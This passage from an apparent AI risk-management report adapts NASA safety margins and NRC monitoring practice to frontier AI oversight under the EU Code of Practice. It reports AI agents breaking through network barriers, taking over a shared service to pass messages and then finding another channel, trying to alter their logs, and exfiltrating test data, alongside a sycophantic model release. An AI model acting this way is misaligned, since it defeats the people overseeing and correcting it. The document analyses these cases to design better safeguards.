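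### Why the factor does not transfer to AI

A frontier AI developer seems to belong near the bottom of NASA's table because of its new technology, rapid scaling and commercial pressure. But it can't simply multiply its risk estimate by five or ten.

Multiplying a calculated risk to allow for unlisted hazards is difficult mainly because few AI risk models contain probabilities, and those that do usually cover a handful of outcomes. Multiplying an unreliable estimate does not make it reliable. Benjamin and colleagues say that their ratios do not apply to an analysis that knowingly leaves out important sources of risk. They also assume that the calculated risk agrees with experience of comparable systems.

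Everett and Dezfuli's method needs a reasonable belief about the total risk. This is easy to form for rockets. The failure rate of mature launchers has levelled off at around 1 in 200, so a new design is unlikely to be better than 1 in 500. For AI, someone can have good grounds to suspect that a list of hazards is incomplete, such as the agents' attack on Hugging Face, without any idea whether the total risk is 1% or 0.001%. Everett and Dezfuli therefore go too far when they say that needing such a belief is no real constraint because nobody without one would have grounds to suspect unknown causes.

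The idea of 125 uses doesn't carry over to chatbots either. A rocket flight tests most of the vehicle, and a failure is obvious. A chatbot completes 125 conversations almost at once, too soon to reveal a harm that takes months to develop. Unlike rockets, chatbots also have millions of users looking for new things to do with them.

The *Code of Practice* (2025) says developers must add a safety margin, something like NASA's, when they decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. The margin should reflect, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. To measure this, a developer could record, for each release, how many of the next year's confirmed incidents followed a pathway already in its risk model. After several releases it would have its own rough ratio, though one based on the number of incidents and not their severity.

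### Monitoring, feedback and corrective action

Drouin and colleagues use three of the principles that govern changes at a reactor to address the risk from causes nobody has recognised: defence in depth, safety margins and performance monitoring. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not try to calculate this risk. Defence in depth means several protective barriers, so that one failure does not lead to a disaster. According to the summary of their guidance, the monitoring is part of a programme of "monitoring, feedback, and corrective action".

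In one of their examples, a plant's operator wants to relax the special inspection and testing rules for some equipment, but there is no agreed way to predict how much less reliable the equipment will become. The operator assumes that failures will increase by a certain factor and shows that even then the plant's risk would rise only slightly. After the change, it monitors the equipment to confirm that failures stay within the assumed factor. The operator has therefore stated its allowance before the decision, and the plant's records can later show if that allowance was too small.

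Monitoring performance against limits works only if people can measure the performance, the limits suit the amount of data the plant will produce, and the monitoring detects a decline early enough. An AI company could meet these conditions for the number of times its agents try to reach a blocked network, but would struggle to meet them for "signs of bad intentions". Measuring things that many pathways to harm have in common also helps. AISI, the UK's AI testing body, discovered its agents' misconduct because data was leaving a test machine, and it could do so without knowing why the data was leaving.

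The NRC also reviews a proposal more closely as its calculated risk approaches the guideline, and is least demanding when the risk is about a tenth of the guideline or less. That gap would cover even NASA's largest margin ratio, since a ratio of 9 multiplies the calculated risk by ten. Drouin and colleagues do not give this as the reason for the gap.

### Safeguards that work without a named pathway

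Some protections for AI systems work against many pathways to harm, including unlisted ones, but few are completely independent of the pathway. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a fire watch, a person who looks out for fires while a barrier is out of service. The watch helps with a slow fire but is useless against an electrical explosion. A developer can therefore ask which kinds of harm would be too fast, too quiet or too widespread for each safeguard.

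**Staged access** means releasing a model to a few users and adding more as evidence accumulates. It limits the damage from any hazard, but a small stage reveals little about rare ones. Suppose a hazard harms one user in 50,000 each week. A stage of 10,000 users has only about an 18% chance of encountering it in a given week, while a million users would have about 20 cases. The people monitoring each stage must also look for the right problems. Users who tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before its launch liked it, so measuring only user approval would not have stopped the release.

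**Limits on tools and permissions** reduce what a model can do, whatever its reasons for acting. An agent without credentials for the live database can't delete it, whether it makes a mistake, is manipulated or is malicious. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that such limits matter, but they don't show that companies apply them well. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, and a misunderstanding about the network left Anthropic's models with no barrier. A developer should try to get past its own limits before relying on them.

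Logging lets people search for a hazard after they learn what to look for, though it prevents nothing by itself. Anthropic found its three breaches by rereading old test records. Logs are less useful if agents can alter them, as some of OpenAI's agents tried to do, so the developer should store them out of the agents' reach.

Being able to withdraw a model limits how long it can cause harm. OpenAI began removing the GPT-4o update within four days of starting the rollout, which it could do because it still had the previous version. Nobody can recall a model whose weights people have downloaded, and withdrawing a model does not undo harm it has already caused, such as a break-in. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement actions from August 2026 can include recalls.

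The evidence for all four safeguards comes from individual cases. No one has compared similar AI releases with and without them, and incidents that a safeguard prevented rarely become public.

### Stopping and restarting in 2026

OpenAI's cyber tests in July 2026 show why the condition for ending a pause matters. After an outage, the company repaired the shared service that its agents had taken over and resumed testing. The agents then found another way to communicate.

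A better condition would have covered the class of behaviour, for example by requiring that testers had tried and failed to pass a message between two agents by any route. Testers could check this without knowing which service the agents would use next.

AISI's response later that month was broader. Its staff stopped every run and reviewed even those that had raised no alarm. They are adding monitoring that can block an action in progress, which could stop some misconduct nobody has described yet. AISI was running tests and had no product to sell, so it lost less by stopping than a company would.

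Anthropic had seen no warning signs of its own and searched its records only because of OpenAI's disclosure. Developers who wait for their own incidents before searching their records will start too late.

OpenAI was cautious with Astra in August when it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. This approach puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. It is a sensible way to allow for weak tests, but a company can't apply it to a hazard nobody has listed, so the company also needs to limit access.

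### When the Code reopens an assessment

The Code's triggers for another review fall under two measures. Measure 1.3 covers a developer's framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risk for all its models. The developer must review the framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework no longer works or that staff are not following it. Such grounds may include a major change in how the developer builds models, and serious incidents or near misses involving its own or similar models.

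Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update its report on a model when there are reasonable grounds to believe that the argument for accepting the model's risks has been seriously weakened. Such grounds can include further training, new tools, more computing power at the time of use, new kinds of use, incidents and near misses, and better methods of testing. If the developer is making the change itself, it must finish the update before it offers the changed model. Changing the two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on a set of puzzle games should count as such a change, even though the model itself stayed the same.

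Incident triggers work only if someone sees that an event bears on the safety argument. OpenAI's responders didn't see this during the July outage because they thought they had a faulty service. Scheduled updates avoid this problem, but the Code's exemption for similarly safe models also covers the six-monthly update of the report, so it removes the scheduled check when people least expect a surprise.

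### Can an allowance for the unknown justify any decision?

In the NASA sum, a calculated risk of 0.5% passes with a margin ratio of 1 and fails with a ratio of 4, so whoever chooses the ratio can decide the result. A regulator could block any product by citing unknown hazards, and a company could release anything by declaring them small. Calling the allowance "precautionary" does not answer this serious objection.

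It is best to set the allowance for unlisted hazards, and the rules for changing it, before anyone sees the results. NASA's table ties the ratio to conditions that an outsider can check, and lowers it to zero after enough experience. The reactor operator in the NRC's example commits to a factor that later failures could contradict. An AI developer could publish the size of each release stage, the permissions its agents will have, and the findings that would widen or narrow them.

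Use without incidents reduces the allowance for frequent harms much faster than the allowance for rare ones. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden hazard. If that hazard would cause an incident in one month out of five, twelve months without an incident reduce the 10% to less than 1%. If it would cause an incident in one month out of a hundred, the same twelve months reduce the 10% only to about 9%. A good record therefore justifies relaxing the limits that guard against frequent, moderate harms, but it is a poor reason to relax those that guard against rare catastrophes, such as keeping an agent away from systems that control physical equipment.

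A developer also has to decide how much of a model's old record still applies to a new version. The Delta rocket began with almost no extra risk from hidden faults, because engineers had already found most of them in its predecessor, Thor. But when NASA changed how it applied foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank to comply with a rule against using Freon, more debris struck the orbiter, and the estimated risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%. A developer that keeps its old allowance for unlisted hazards after an update should have to show why the update is more like Delta than the foam change. Until it can, it should return the model to an earlier stage of access.
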